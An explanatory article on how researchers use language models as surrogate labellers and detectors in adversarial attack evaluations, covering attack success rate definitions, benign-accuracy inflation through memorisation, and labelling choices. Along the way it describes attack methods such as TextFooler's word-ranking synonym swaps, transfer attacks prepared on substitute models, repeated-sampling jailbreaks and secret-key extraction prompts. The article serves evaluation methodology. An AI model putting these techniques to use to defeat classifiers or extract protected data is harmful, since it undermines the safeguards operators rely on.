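# Language models as surrogate classifiers in attack evaluations, and why their accuracy on unmodified inputs comes out too high

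## What a surrogate classifier does in an attack evaluation

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as real and fake news. An attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to an input that makes the program choose the wrong class. To measure how well an attack works, researchers need to know which class each input belongs to before and after the change. People or purpose-built detectors used to supply these labels, but many researchers now use a general-purpose language model such as GPT-4o. A language model used this way is called a surrogate classifier, or surrogate for short. The label it should reproduce, such as a majority vote among several people or a fact-checker's verdict, is called the reference label.

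The following example is invented and is used throughout. A website runs a filter that flags fake news, and a researcher wants to know whether rewording a fake article could get it past the filter. The researcher collects 100 articles, 40 that fact-checkers found fake and 60 that they found real, and runs them through the filter. The researcher then rewords every article without changing its claims and runs the filter again. It labels 90 articles correctly the first time and 58 the second.

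Published experiments are set up in much the same way. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) used their word-substitution program, TextFooler, to attack a fake-news classifier built on BERT, an early language model. Changing only about 12% of the words reduced the classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3%. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) studies fake-news detectors when a language model changes an article's sentiment.

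The articles before rewording are benign inputs, even the fake ones, because "benign" means only that nobody has attacked the input. The reworded articles are adversarial inputs, and the system under attack is the victim model.

### What the attacker can see, and a second meaning of "surrogate"

The researcher in this case has no access to the filter's code or training data, so the test is a black-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses this term for attacks in which the attacker knows little or nothing about how a system works and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture, and a gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two.

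Black-box attackers differ in how much of the victim model's output they see. TextFooler needs the victim's confidence scores. It deletes each word of a text in turn, records how far the victim's confidence in the correct label falls, and ranks the words by that fall. It then swaps words for close synonyms, starting from the top of the ranking, until the label changes. An attacker who sees only the final label can't rank words this way. *LBA* (2026) presents an attack for that harder setting, with a tight limit on queries.

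"Surrogate" also has another meaning, which causes some confusion. To attack a closed system, an attacker can train a local model, find changes that cause errors on it, and send the altered inputs to the real target in the hope that they cause errors there too. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) did this to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, and the classifier misclassified 84.24% of the inputs. That paper calls the local model a "substitute", but others call it a "surrogate". Papers still use the term this way. For example, *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) prepares its inputs on three small local models, which it calls surrogates, before trying them on language models. Such a model helps the attacker prepare inputs but does not label anything in the evaluation. From here on, "surrogate"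 means only the language model that assigns labels.

### Three jobs

A language model can take over three different jobs in an attack evaluation, and its mistakes do different damage in each.

One is the label check, which confirms that each reworded article still deserves its original label. If the rewording accidentally turns a false claim into a true one, a filter that lets the article through is right and the attack has achieved nothing. *LBA* uses GPT-4o for this check and reports the share of altered texts to which GPT-4o assigns the original label. On short film reviews, GPT-4o assigned the original label to 91.5% of the unaltered texts but only 66.2% of those altered by the LBA attack, which was the best result among the five attacks compared. In the remaining third, the alteration may have changed the review's sentiment, or GPT-4o may have made the same kind of error as the victim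 model. The percentage does not distinguish between these cases. Ten volunteers labelled a smaller set of reviews, altered under a looser query limit, and matched the original label 70.4% of the time, so many of the alterations had probably damaged the reviews.

A language model can also work as a stand-in detector. If a website does not give researchers access to its filter, they may prompt a language model to flag fake news and attack that model instead, which makes the surrogate the victim model as well. Existing detectors can also become unavailable. Perspective API, a Google service that scores the toxicity of online comments, has been a standard tool for researchers, but its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct support for migration. Some researchers had already switched to language models for other reasons.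 *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration on the platform X, used them because Perspective returns the likelihood that a text is toxic, and the study needed to measure how toxic it was. It first compared the models' scores with a human-annotated benchmark and found a reasonably strong correlation.

The remaining job is to judge whether an attack succeeded. Many attacks now target chatbots, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The victim's output is free text, so someone or something has to judge whether the attack worked. This judge may be a person, a search for certain phrases or a language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge a study uses from the true criterion of success, which it likens to an expert's ruling on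 whether the response breaks a stated policy. A study is meant to support conclusions about the criterion, but it records only the judge's decisions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges report considerably more success than people do.

In the fake-news case, using the same model with the same prompt as both the stand-in detector and the label check would invalidate the experiment. Every reworded article that the detector mislabeled would also fail the label check, so the researcher would discard it as a bad rewrite. The attack's measured success rate would then be zero, however good the attack was.

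### The human judges

People did the label check before researchers used language models for it. Jin and colleagues drew 100 film reviews and 100 examples from SNLI, an inference task in which the reader decides whether one sentence follows from another. They shuffled the originals with TextFooler's altered versions and asked two native English speakers to label each text. The altered version received the same label as the original for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI examples.

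Those figures are hard to interpret on their own because people don't label even unmodified text with perfect consistency, so some of the missing 8% would be missing without any attack. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, measured human accuracy on both original and altered texts. Five workers labelled each text, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. On film reviews, accuracy was 92% for the originals and 90% for the altered texts, so the attack had changed the meaning very little. On news topics, it fell from 90% to 81%, which is a real loss of meaning.

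In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues listed four requirements that an altered text may have to meet, depending on the purpose of the attack: it keeps its meaning, it stays grammatical, it stays close to the original character by character, and it does not look altered. They proposed testing the last requirement separately, since a text can keep its meaning and its label and still strike a reader as odd. In their test, judges saw a shuffled mix of real and altered film reviews and guessed which ones a computer had changed. The judges reached 69.2% accuracy on TextFooler's output, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

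Jin and colleagues asked judges whether altered sentences were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the originals, and the ratings averaged 0.91 out of 1 on film reviews. Morris and colleagues thought this question was too easy, because people will call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words matter. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, below their proposed pass mark of 4.

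Then they tightened TextFooler's rules until its output passed, and its success rate against BERT on film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The stricter rules presumably rejected some valid rewrites too, so the true rate may be higher than 10.6%. But the attack's search procedure and the victim model stayed the same, so the 76-point drop came from changing the standard for what counts as a valid rewrite. When a surrogate checks the labels, it applies the standard for validity.

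### Measuring the attack

In this example, a language model is the stand-in detector for the same 100 articles. We assume for now that every reworded article kept its original label. The table pairs each article's result before rewording with its result afterwards.

| Model's label | Fake articles | Real articles | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before, right after | 11 | 43 | 54 |
| Right before, wrong after | 23 | 13 | 36 |
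| Wrong before, right after | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong before, wrong after | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Benign accuracy is the share of benign inputs that the surrogate labels correctly, which is 54 plus 36, or 90%. Attacked accuracy is the share of adversarial inputs that it labels correctly, which is 54 plus 4, or 58%.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that are successful. This definition doesn't specify what counts as a success or which attempts belong in the denominator, so the same table of results can give several different rates.

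| What counts as a success | Out of | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label after rewording | all 100 articles | 42% |
| A label that went from right to wrong | all 100 articles | 36% |
| A label that went from right to wrong | the 90 first labelled correctly | 40% |
| A fake article that the model first caught and then missed | the 34 fakes first caught | 68% |

The 42% figure includes six articles that the model had already mislabelled before the attack. This error is larger with a weak model. If benign accuracy is 70% and the attack changes nothing, counting every wrong label gives an ASR of 30%, while counting only the items first labelled correctly gives the correct value of zero. Meng and Wattenhofer restrict their success rates in this way so that errors on clean examples do not confound the result, and Morris and colleagues define an attack as starting from an input that the model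 gets right.

Other papers don't make clear whether their success rate counts inputs the model already misclassified before the attack. Jin and colleagues divide the number of wrong predictions by "the total number of adversarial examples", which could mean either. On the inference task, one victim model's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, and they report a success rate of 95.8%. That is the fall of 80.8 points divided by 84.3, so they left those inputs out. Counting every wrong label would have given 96.5%. The two rates are close here only because the attack succeeded on nearly every input the model had classified correctly.

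The label check also affects the attack success rate (ASR). If nine of the 36 articles whose classification went from right to wrong had lost their original claim in the rewording, those nine are bad rewrites and don't count as successes. With all 90 attempts still in the denominator, ASR drops from 40% to 30%.

Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error the model makes. With "fake" as the positive class, sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of fake articles that the model flags, and specificity is the share of real articles that it passes. Before rewording, sensitivity is 34 out of 40 (85%) and specificity is 56 out of 60 (93%). Afterwards they are 30% and 77%. Accuracy fell by 32 points, but sensitivity, which is what matters to the website, fell by 55. In other cases, real articles can be the ones more often misclassified. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a real article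 look fake to the classifier and much harder to make a fake one look real.

Precision is the share of flagged articles that are fake. Before rewording, the model flags 38 articles and 34 of them are fake, so precision is 89%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision depends on how common fakes are. On a site where 100 of 10,000 articles are fake, the same model would catch 85 of the fakes and wrongly flag 660 real articles, so precision would be 11%.

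For a success judge, the positives are the responses that truly meet the criterion for a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the judge's errors pass into the reported rate. If α is the true probability of success, then on average

ASR = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α).

In their example, two victim systems are equally vulnerable (α = 0.5), and a judge is 80% accurate on the outputs of both. On the first system's outputs, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, which gives an expected ASR of 0.60. On the second system's outputs, it has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84, which gives an expected ASR of 0.46. Reporting only a judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough.

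Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that ASR in jailbreak studies usually measures the share of harmful requests that succeed, however many tries each one takes. They re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first method sampled 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the second sampled one response per request. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. In their own test, they sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses highly random, and reached an ASR of 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 0.88 on that model, with a somewhat different judge. Repeated tries may therefore account for much of the success credited to jailbreaks.

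The ASR of 40% in the fake-news case is calculated from the 90 articles that the model labelled correctly before the attack. If the model got some of those right without assessing them, the measured effect of the attack is also wrong. Memorisation occurs when a model recalls an item or its outcome from training. This is probably why Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, saw near-perfect scores without search access on old claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Search-time contamination occurs when a model with search access retrieves the test item, its source or its answer during the evaluation, such as a fact-checker's published verdict on the claim. Leakage is the general term for any way the label, or a cue that stands in for it, reaches the classifier. Chen and colleagues suspect such a cue on the fact-checking site PolitiFact,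 where recent false claims tend to be sensational enough for a model to pick out with little factual knowledge.

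## Choosing the surrogate and fixing its labelling rule

A surrogate's labels depend on many choices, such as which model to use, how to word the prompt and what to do when the model won't answer. The researcher should write these choices down before labelling anything, because someone who can change them after seeing the results can get almost any result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models they tried led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. In 94.4% of cases where no real effect existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one.

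The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Researchers therefore lose little by settling on one reasonable prompt. The danger is in trying several and keeping the one that gives the most flattering results. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the configuration in advance and report every configuration they tried.

### Whose verdict the surrogate stands for

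In the fake-news case, the surrogate could stand for fact-checkers, for ordinary readers or for the website's filter.

Fact-checkers' verdicts are the right standard for judging whether an article is true. But they rest on evidence from outside the article, so a model that sees only the text has to rely on what it learned in training or on cues such as tone. A majority vote among readers is the right standard for judging whether a reworded article would fool people. The website's own filter is the right standard for judging whether the attack would get past it. In that case, the surrogate has to reproduce the filter's mistakes as well as its correct labels, so a more accurate model can be a worse surrogate.

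Equal accuracy doesn't make two classifiers interchangeable. The filter and the language model each label 90 of the 100 original articles correctly, but if they mislabel different articles, they disagree on 20 of the 100.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) describes a related error, the surrogate fallacy, in which researchers generalise findings from specific language models to other models, or to whole classes of models, without enough testing. In that paper, a "surrogate" is a model that researchers test in place of the ones they make claims about, whether or not it labels anything.

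Evertz and colleagues looked for this and eight other pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers from a team of 15 independently rated each paper against written guidelines, then discussed their differences. They referred 25 of the 648 ratings to a larger group. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them.

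The reviewers found the surrogate fallacy in 34 papers (47%), but this figure is rough. In 19 of these they rated it only partly present, a rating that covers vague claims about language models in general. They also agreed less on this pitfall than on any other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 compared with an average of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Whether robustness carries over between models

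*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* directly tests whether one kind of classifier can stand in for another. The classifiers sort network connections into normal traffic and several kinds of attack, using measurements such as the number of bytes sent. The study altered only measurements that an attacker controls, and prepared the changes using a local model built from decision trees. It then gave the same altered inputs to seven language models, LightGBM (another classifier built from decision trees) and a small neural network.

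The table gives the average ASR among connections that the classifier had labelled correctly before the change.

| Data set | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29% | 33% | 6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69% | 48% | 22% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54% | 8% | 1% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 31% | 44% | 4% |

On RT-IoT2022, the attack nearly always failed against LightGBM but succeeded against the language models more than half the time. On HIKARI-2021, it succeeded more often against LightGBM than against the language models. So robustness measured on one kind of model doesn't predict robustness on the other, and there is no consistent direction in which to correct it. Robustness also differs between language models. On RT-IoT2022, the attack succeeded 42% of the time against Mistral-7B and 71% against LLaMA3-8B.

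The neural network's figures may be low because alterations prepared on a tree-based model transfer badly to a neural network. An attack prepared on a similar network might do much better, so the low figures don't show that the network is robust.

The effects of defences didn't transfer from LightGBM to language models either. Rounding the measurements before classification cut the attack's success against LightGBM by 57–60% at one setting. Against the two language models tested at that setting, it cut success by 7% for one and raised it by 14% for the other.

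The study used fairly small open models and did not check that the altered traffic would still work as an attack, so its percentages are weak evidence about real networks. The comparison between classifiers is more reliable because all of them received the same inputs.

### The written rule for each class

A model asked only for "real" or "fake" has to decide for itself how to label a true story that contains one false detail. A written rule can settle such cases, but published rules are often incomplete, because trained coders also rely on conventions that nobody wrote down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a scheme for labelling how politicians claim credit for EU decisions. The original coders, after several rounds of training, reached an agreement score of 0.78. Independent coders who had only the published rules, as a language model would, reached about 0.43.

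Comparing the surrogate's labels with people's won't necessarily expose a gap in the labelling rule. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates a definition of "protest" that leaves out the condition that excludes violent events. People and language models then both label violent events as protests, so the mistake doesn't show up as disagreement between them.

Tai and Li propose checking the rule before using it. The researcher runs the model on labelled texts, finds the class with the worst results and reads five to ten of the errors. An error can occur because the model ignored a clear rule, the rule was unclear or the reference label was wrong. The researcher rewrites the rule only if it was unclear, then tests the new wording on fresh texts. In reports of political violence in Pakistan, the worst class was "Other", which the rules defined mainly as whatever fitted nowhere else. Tai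 and Li gave it positive conditions and tightened the neighbouring definition of "assassination". On new reports, the F1 score for "Other", which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.43 to 0.54. However, a rewrite that improved the credit-claiming labels from Google's Gemma model made Llama's worse, so the test has to use the model that will do the labelling.

High accuracy doesn't prove that a model is following the rule. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped definitions between labels, so that "rally" might come with the definition of another kind of protest. On US protest reports, Mistral-7B followed the supplied definition 10.8% of the time and kept to the label's original meaning 55.8% of the time. The test is harsh, since a person might also take a swapped definition for a misprint, but it shows that a model's prior associations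 with a word can override the written rule. A model may well associate "fake" with a sensational tone. To check for this, the researcher can relabel a sample with neutral class names, as Tai and Li did, and see whether the results change.

Worked examples in the prompt have a stronger effect. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples to match swapped definitions, Mistral's F1 score under the new definitions rose from 0.22 to 0.57. Examples that contradict the rule will therefore make the model's labels follow it less often.

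### The exact model version

Evertz and colleagues call it "model ambiguity" when a paper doesn't give enough detail to identify the exact model. It was the most common pitfall, fully present in 53 of the 72 papers (74%), and none of those papers discussed it.

A replication of a published method for detecting hateful tweets shows how much the model version matters. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 found 82% of the hateful tweets, a January 2024 version found 41%, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, found 62%. Precision was 87%, 96% and 88% respectively. The outputs suggest that the newer versions applied the label "hate" only to texts that incite violence or hatred, and labelled mere insults as toxic. The prompt evidently allowed both readings, so a more exact rule might have narrowed the gap between versions.

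In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues told models to keep a secret key, then tried 1,000 times to extract it from each. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed it in 4.6% and 16.1% of attempts. Open models also vary with quantisation, the storage of a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. At 8 bits, CodeLlama 7B revealed the key in 14% of attempts with one distributor's copy and 63% with another's. Evertz and colleagues suggest that heavy quantisation makes models more vulnerable, but one copy of Llama 2 was most resistant at 2 bits, the heaviest level tested. It seems safer to treat each packaged copy as a separate model.

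A closed model may be the most accurate choice, but its provider can change or withdraw it, while a downloaded open-weight model stays the same. For a closed model, the specification should give the full version identifier, the access date and whether the model was accessed through an API or a website. For an open model, it should give the source, the commit hash (which identifies the exact files) and the quantisation level.

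An unnoticed update to the surrogate model can look like an effect of the attack if the researcher labels the original articles before the update and the reworded ones after it. Labelling both sets in one session, in mixed order, avoids this.

### The prompt and the reading of the answer

The layout of the prompt can also change the measured effect. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three small open models whether news articles were real or fake, with the options marked A and B. Models tend to favour A whatever it stands for, so they varied which letter meant "fake" from article to article. They kept the same order for an article and all its rewordings so that a switch in letters could not change the label.

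In the network-traffic study, whether the attack seemed to work depended on how the data was formatted. When the prompt to LLaMA3-8B listed measurements as plain name-and-value pairs, the prepared alterations beat random ones of the same size in all six comparisons. When the prompt used JSON, random alterations did as well or better. A study of a real system should therefore use the same format as that system.

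The researcher must also decide how to turn the model's output into a label. One option is to have the model write an answer and use a program to search it for the label. The other is to use the model's probabilities. A language model writes in units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researcher can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" without having the model write anything. This takes little compute and gives a graded score. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) uses such scores to send uncertain items to human annotators. Users of many closed models can't see these probabilities, so they have to rely on written answers.

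Label probabilities can mislead when the model's most likely first token isn't a label. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied models that choose the better of two responses. In one test, three Qwen3 models would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12–49% of pairs. Forcing a choice on those pairs nearly always selected the response shown first. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so an accuracy check could miss the problem. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the model's most likely first token is a verdict.

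A model that gives its verdict first sometimes reaches the opposite one in the reasoning that follows, on up to 5.5% of pairs. Letting the model reason before it answers avoids this conflict, but the verdict's probability is then no longer useful as a graded score. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the probability of the final verdict after written reasoning was never below 0.99998, because the reasoning had already settled the verdict.

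### The threshold

If the surrogate gives a graded score, the researcher has to choose the probability at which an article counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real articles, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse for the website. The researcher should choose the threshold on separate articles, because tuning it on the test articles inflates benign accuracy. Choosing a new threshold for the reworded articles would hide part of the attack's effect.

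A threshold that works on original articles may fail badly on reworded ones. Singh and colleagues tested their models on fake articles rewritten in the style of reputable news outlets and real ones rewritten in the style of tabloids. Accuracy on the originals ranged from 59% to 89%. The most damaging set of rewrites reduced it to between 31% and 41%, which is worse than guessing, but the models stayed just as confident. On one data set, Llama's confidence had matched its accuracy almost exactly before the attack. Sending only low-confidence articles to human reviewers would therefore miss many of the errors the attack causes.

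### Refusals, long articles and tools

Some models refuse to label offensive or dangerous text, and these refusals aren't random. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to make hateful texts less toxic refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the time, with the highest rates on a data set that names many social groups. The rates may differ for classification, but discarding the refused items could still remove one kind of content more than others.

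How refusals are counted also changes the ASR. Suppose that six of the 36 "wrong" labels in the fake-news case were actually refusals. Counting them as successful attacks gives 36 out of 90, or 40%. Discarding them gives 30 out of 84, or 36%. Counting them as failed attacks gives 30 out of 90, or 33%. The right choice depends on what the website does with an article its filter can't label. The network-traffic study counted every answer it couldn't match to a label as a misclassification, so an alteration that merely garbled the answer counted as a success.

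*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" and for responses shorter than 50 characters. The length test would discard every valid one-letter answer, so the study didn't apply it to single-character ratings.

When an input exceeds a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, software may cut off the end without warning. Evertz and colleagues found this truncation in about a third of the papers, counting partial and likely cases. They measured the length of vulnerable functions in three collections of computer code and found that about half exceeded 512 tokens, the limit of many older models. Of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities, eight used at least one model with a window of 512 tokens or less. In one real vulnerability, the faulty line begins at token 692, so such a model would not receive it. Evertz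 and colleagues didn't measure how much truncation lowers accuracy.

Many newer models have much larger context windows, but researchers still shorten texts to save money. In an attack evaluation, rewording can lengthen an article and push the false claim past the cutoff. The label then changes because the claim is missing, but researchers count the change as a successful attack. Counting the tokens in every prompt before the run prevents this.

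The specification must also list the tools the model may use, above all web search, which could lead it to the fact-checkers' published verdict.

### A specification for the fake-news case

Here the language model is the stand-in detector, and the details are invented.

| Decision | Specification |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The fact-checkers' verdict on each original article. The results apply to this model and prompt, and support no claim about the website's filter. |
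| Rule | "Fake" means that the article's main factual claim is false, and "real" means that it is true. Ignore tone, style and minor details. |
| Model | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, unquantised, on the researcher's own computers. Record the source, commit hash and software version. |
| Prompt | The rule, the full article, then options A and B, with no worked examples. Vary the order of "real" and "fake" between articles, but keep it the same for an article and its rewording. |
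| Reading | Compare the probabilities of A and B as the first token. If another token is more likely than both, let the model write up to 500 tokens and take the letter it settles on. Report how often this happens. |
| Threshold | Label an article "fake" if that option's share of the combined probability of A and B is above 0.5. Check this on 200 other articles before the test, then leave it alone. |
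| Refusals | Try once more, then record "no label". This counts as an error in both accuracy figures. It doesn't count as a successful attack, because the website would hold the article for review. Also report the ASR with these cases counted as successes. |
| Long articles | Allow 8,000 tokens for the prompt and article, and never cut the text. If either version of an article is too long, exclude both and report the number. |
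| Tools | None, including web search. |
| Label check | Two people who haven't seen the model's labels decide whether each reworded article still makes the same main claim. A third settles disagreements. |
| Success | The model labels the original correctly and gives the reworded version the wrong label, and the reworded version passes the label check. Divide by all originals labelled correctly. |
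| Order of work | Register this table first. Then label original and reworded articles in one session, in mixed order. Report any later change along with the results from before it. |

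## How an inflated benign score distorts the measured effect of an attack

In the fake-news case, the surrogate labelled 90 of the 100 original articles correctly and 58 of the reworded ones. It may have recognised some of the originals through memory, search or leakage instead of judging them, so the drop from 90 to 58 doesn't measure how much the attack reduces the surrogate's accuracy on articles it doesn't recognise. The researcher needs that figure because a website's filter mostly handles new articles that nobody has fact-checked yet.

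### A formula for the measured drop

The following calculation is an illustration and comes from no published study. It uses four quantities:

- r is the share of articles that the surrogate recognises. It always labels these correctly.
- a is the probability that it labels any other article correctly before the attack.
- a′ is the same probability after the attack.
- k is the share of the recognised articles that the attack makes unrecognisable. The surrogate then has to judge these like any other reworded article, so it gets them right with probability a′.

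Before the attack, the surrogate gets all the recognised articles right and a share a of the rest:

benign accuracy = r + (1 − r)a

After the attack, it still recognises a share r(1 − k) of all the articles and has to judge the others:

attacked accuracy = r(1 − k) + rka′ + (1 − r)a′

Subtracting one from the other gives

measured drop = (1 − r)(a − a′) + rk(1 − a′).

The attack's true effect on judgement is a − a′. The measured drop includes only a fraction 1 − r of this effect, because recognition hides the damage on the other articles. The drop also includes rk(1 − a′), which comes from articles that the surrogate recognised before the attack and gets wrong after it.

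Two very different attacks can therefore produce the same figures.

| | Harmless attack | Damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share recognised (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Judgement before (a) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Judgement after (a′) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Recognition destroyed (k) | 1 | 0 |
| Benign accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Attacked accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Measured drop | 15 points | 15 points |
| True drop | 0 points | 30 points |

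Of 100 unmodified articles, the surrogate correctly classifies all 50 that it recognises and 35 of the other 50, for a total of 85. The harmless attack stops it from recognising any articles, but it still classifies unrecognised articles with 70% accuracy, so it gets 70 right. The damaging attack doesn't affect the 50 recognised articles but reduces the number of correct classifications among the others from 35 to 20, so the total is also 70.

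### Why the error can run either way

The measured drop minus the true drop is r[k(1 − a′) − (a − a′)]. The evaluation overstates the attack's effect when k is greater than (a − a′)/(1 − a′) and understates it when k is smaller. For the damaging attack, the measured and true drops are equal at k = 0.5. If that attack also destroyed all recognition (k = 1), the measured drop would be 45 points instead of the true 30.

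A researcher who suspects an inflated benign score therefore can't tell from that alone whether the attack is weaker or stronger than it looks. The error also differs between attacks. Swapping a few words for synonyms probably leaves an article recognisable, while rewriting every sentence may not. Suppose that two such attacks reduce the surrogate's accuracy when it relies on judgement from 70% to 55%, and that it recognises half the originals. The measured drop is 7.5 points for the synonym attack (k = 0) and 30 for the full rewrite (k = 1), although both reduce accuracy from judgement by 15 points.

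Given r and k, the formulas can also be solved for the true drop. The table shows the results for the observed fall from 90% to 58%.

| Share recognised | All recognition destroyed | Half destroyed | None destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 points | 32 points | 32 points |
| 20% | 30 points | 34 points | 40 points |
| 50% | 22 points | 36 points | 64 points |

A drop of 64 points would mean that the surrogate judged only 16% of the unrecognised articles correctly after the attack. That is unlikely, since even the most damaging rewrites in Singh and colleagues' study left accuracy at 31%. But with a recognised share of just 20%, the true drop could still be anywhere between 30 and 40 points. The researcher has to estimate r separately for looked-up, remembered and leaked answers, because each needs a different test.

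### Counting only the articles first labelled correctly

Calculating ASR only from articles that the surrogate first labelled correctly doesn't solve the problem, because the surrogate got all the recognised articles right, so none of them are excluded. In the example, their share rises from 50% (50 of 100 articles) to 59% (50 of 85).

If neither attack turns a wrong label into a right one, both flip 15 of the 85 articles, an ASR of 18%. Among the 35 articles that the surrogate judged correctly without recognising them, the harmless attack flips none and the damaging attack flips 15, or 43%. The researcher would have to exclude the recognised articles to get these figures, but usually doesn't know which ones they are.

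### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a surrogate either recognises an article or doesn't, but a surrogate may recall an article only partly and still have to judge part of it. The formula also assumes that recognised articles are as hard to judge as the rest, which may be false for a famous hoax. A surrogate can also recall the wrong verdict, or find one that disagrees with the reference label.

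The formula also assumes that rewording never changes an article's correct label. If rewording does change it, a surrogate that still recognises the article may give the old label, which is now wrong. A surrogate used for the label check would then approve a rewrite that changed the label. These errors need their own correction.

### Lost recognition, lost information and real weaknesses

Computer code is useful for studying these effects because obfuscation can make a program harder to read without changing what it does. If a language model finds fewer security flaws after obfuscation, it may no longer recognise the code, it may have lost information it could legitimately use, or it may have a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

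*RustMizan* (2026), a test set of 42 known vulnerabilities in Rust programs, includes an experiment on lost recognition. The researchers deliberately trained three open models on the test items, which raised the models' F1 scores for locating the vulnerable lines by 47–72 points. Rewriting the code, for example by renaming variables and changing the form of loops, then cut the scores by 44–77 points. This removed most or all of the benefit of having seen the answers, so k in the formula was close to 1.

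A drop like this is convincing evidence of contamination only if the rewritten items are no harder than the originals. Researchers can check this by testing a model that has never seen the originals. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) made this comparison for models that read both images and text. Models trained on the test items lost up to 46 points on altered versions, while the scores of models that had not seen the items stayed fairly stable.

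A score can also fall because the change to the input removes useful information. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to summarise a program that plays Minesweeper. It identified the game when the code had its original names, such as "MinesweeperGame" and "check_won", but when these were replaced with meaningless names, it described the code line by line and never mentioned the game. Across the data set, its score for summarising whole classes of code fell from 87.3 to 58.7. A human reader would also find the code harder to understand without the original names, so the fall doesn't show that the model had memorised anything.

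An attack exploits a real weakness when it adds a false cue that the model should have ignored. *RustMizan* also tested four large models that it had not trained on the items, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4. Neutral rewriting changed their average score by only half a point, while misleading comments and names reduced it from 21.0 to 15.4. Since rewriting alone had so little effect, most of the drop probably came from the false cues. But the neutral result doesn't rule out memory in individual cases. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro cited a vulnerability's official identifier and specific line numbers from memory.

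The same comparison would help in the fake-news case. The researcher could paraphrase every article without trying to fool the filter, then measure how far accuracy drops from the paraphrases, rather than the originals, to the attacked articles. If the paraphrase and the attack destroy the same recognition, this drop equals (1 − r(1 − k))(a − a′). It equals the true effect when k = 1 but still understates it when k = 0, because the surrogate recognises the articles in both versions.

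Le and colleagues tested for memorization more directly. They asked models to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, but supplied new inputs that changed the correct answer. GPT-4o gave the old answer 13 times. It did so 5 times after the researchers replaced the variable names with strings of near-identical characters, and twice after they used misleading names instead.

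They conclude that names trigger recall of memorised answers. But lost recall doesn't explain most of the fall in accuracy on the original inputs. Misleading names reduced recall more than look-alike names did, yet they lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 82.9% to 82.3%, while look-alike names lowered it to 68.7%. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer on these problems, and its accuracy still fell from 99.3% to 91.8% with look-alike names. The simplest explanation is that look-alike names are hard to tell apart.

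Three studies of vulnerability detection show how hard it is to separate these causes in an experiment that wasn't designed to do so. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the studies' designs matter more here than their percentages.

### Obfuscated C functions

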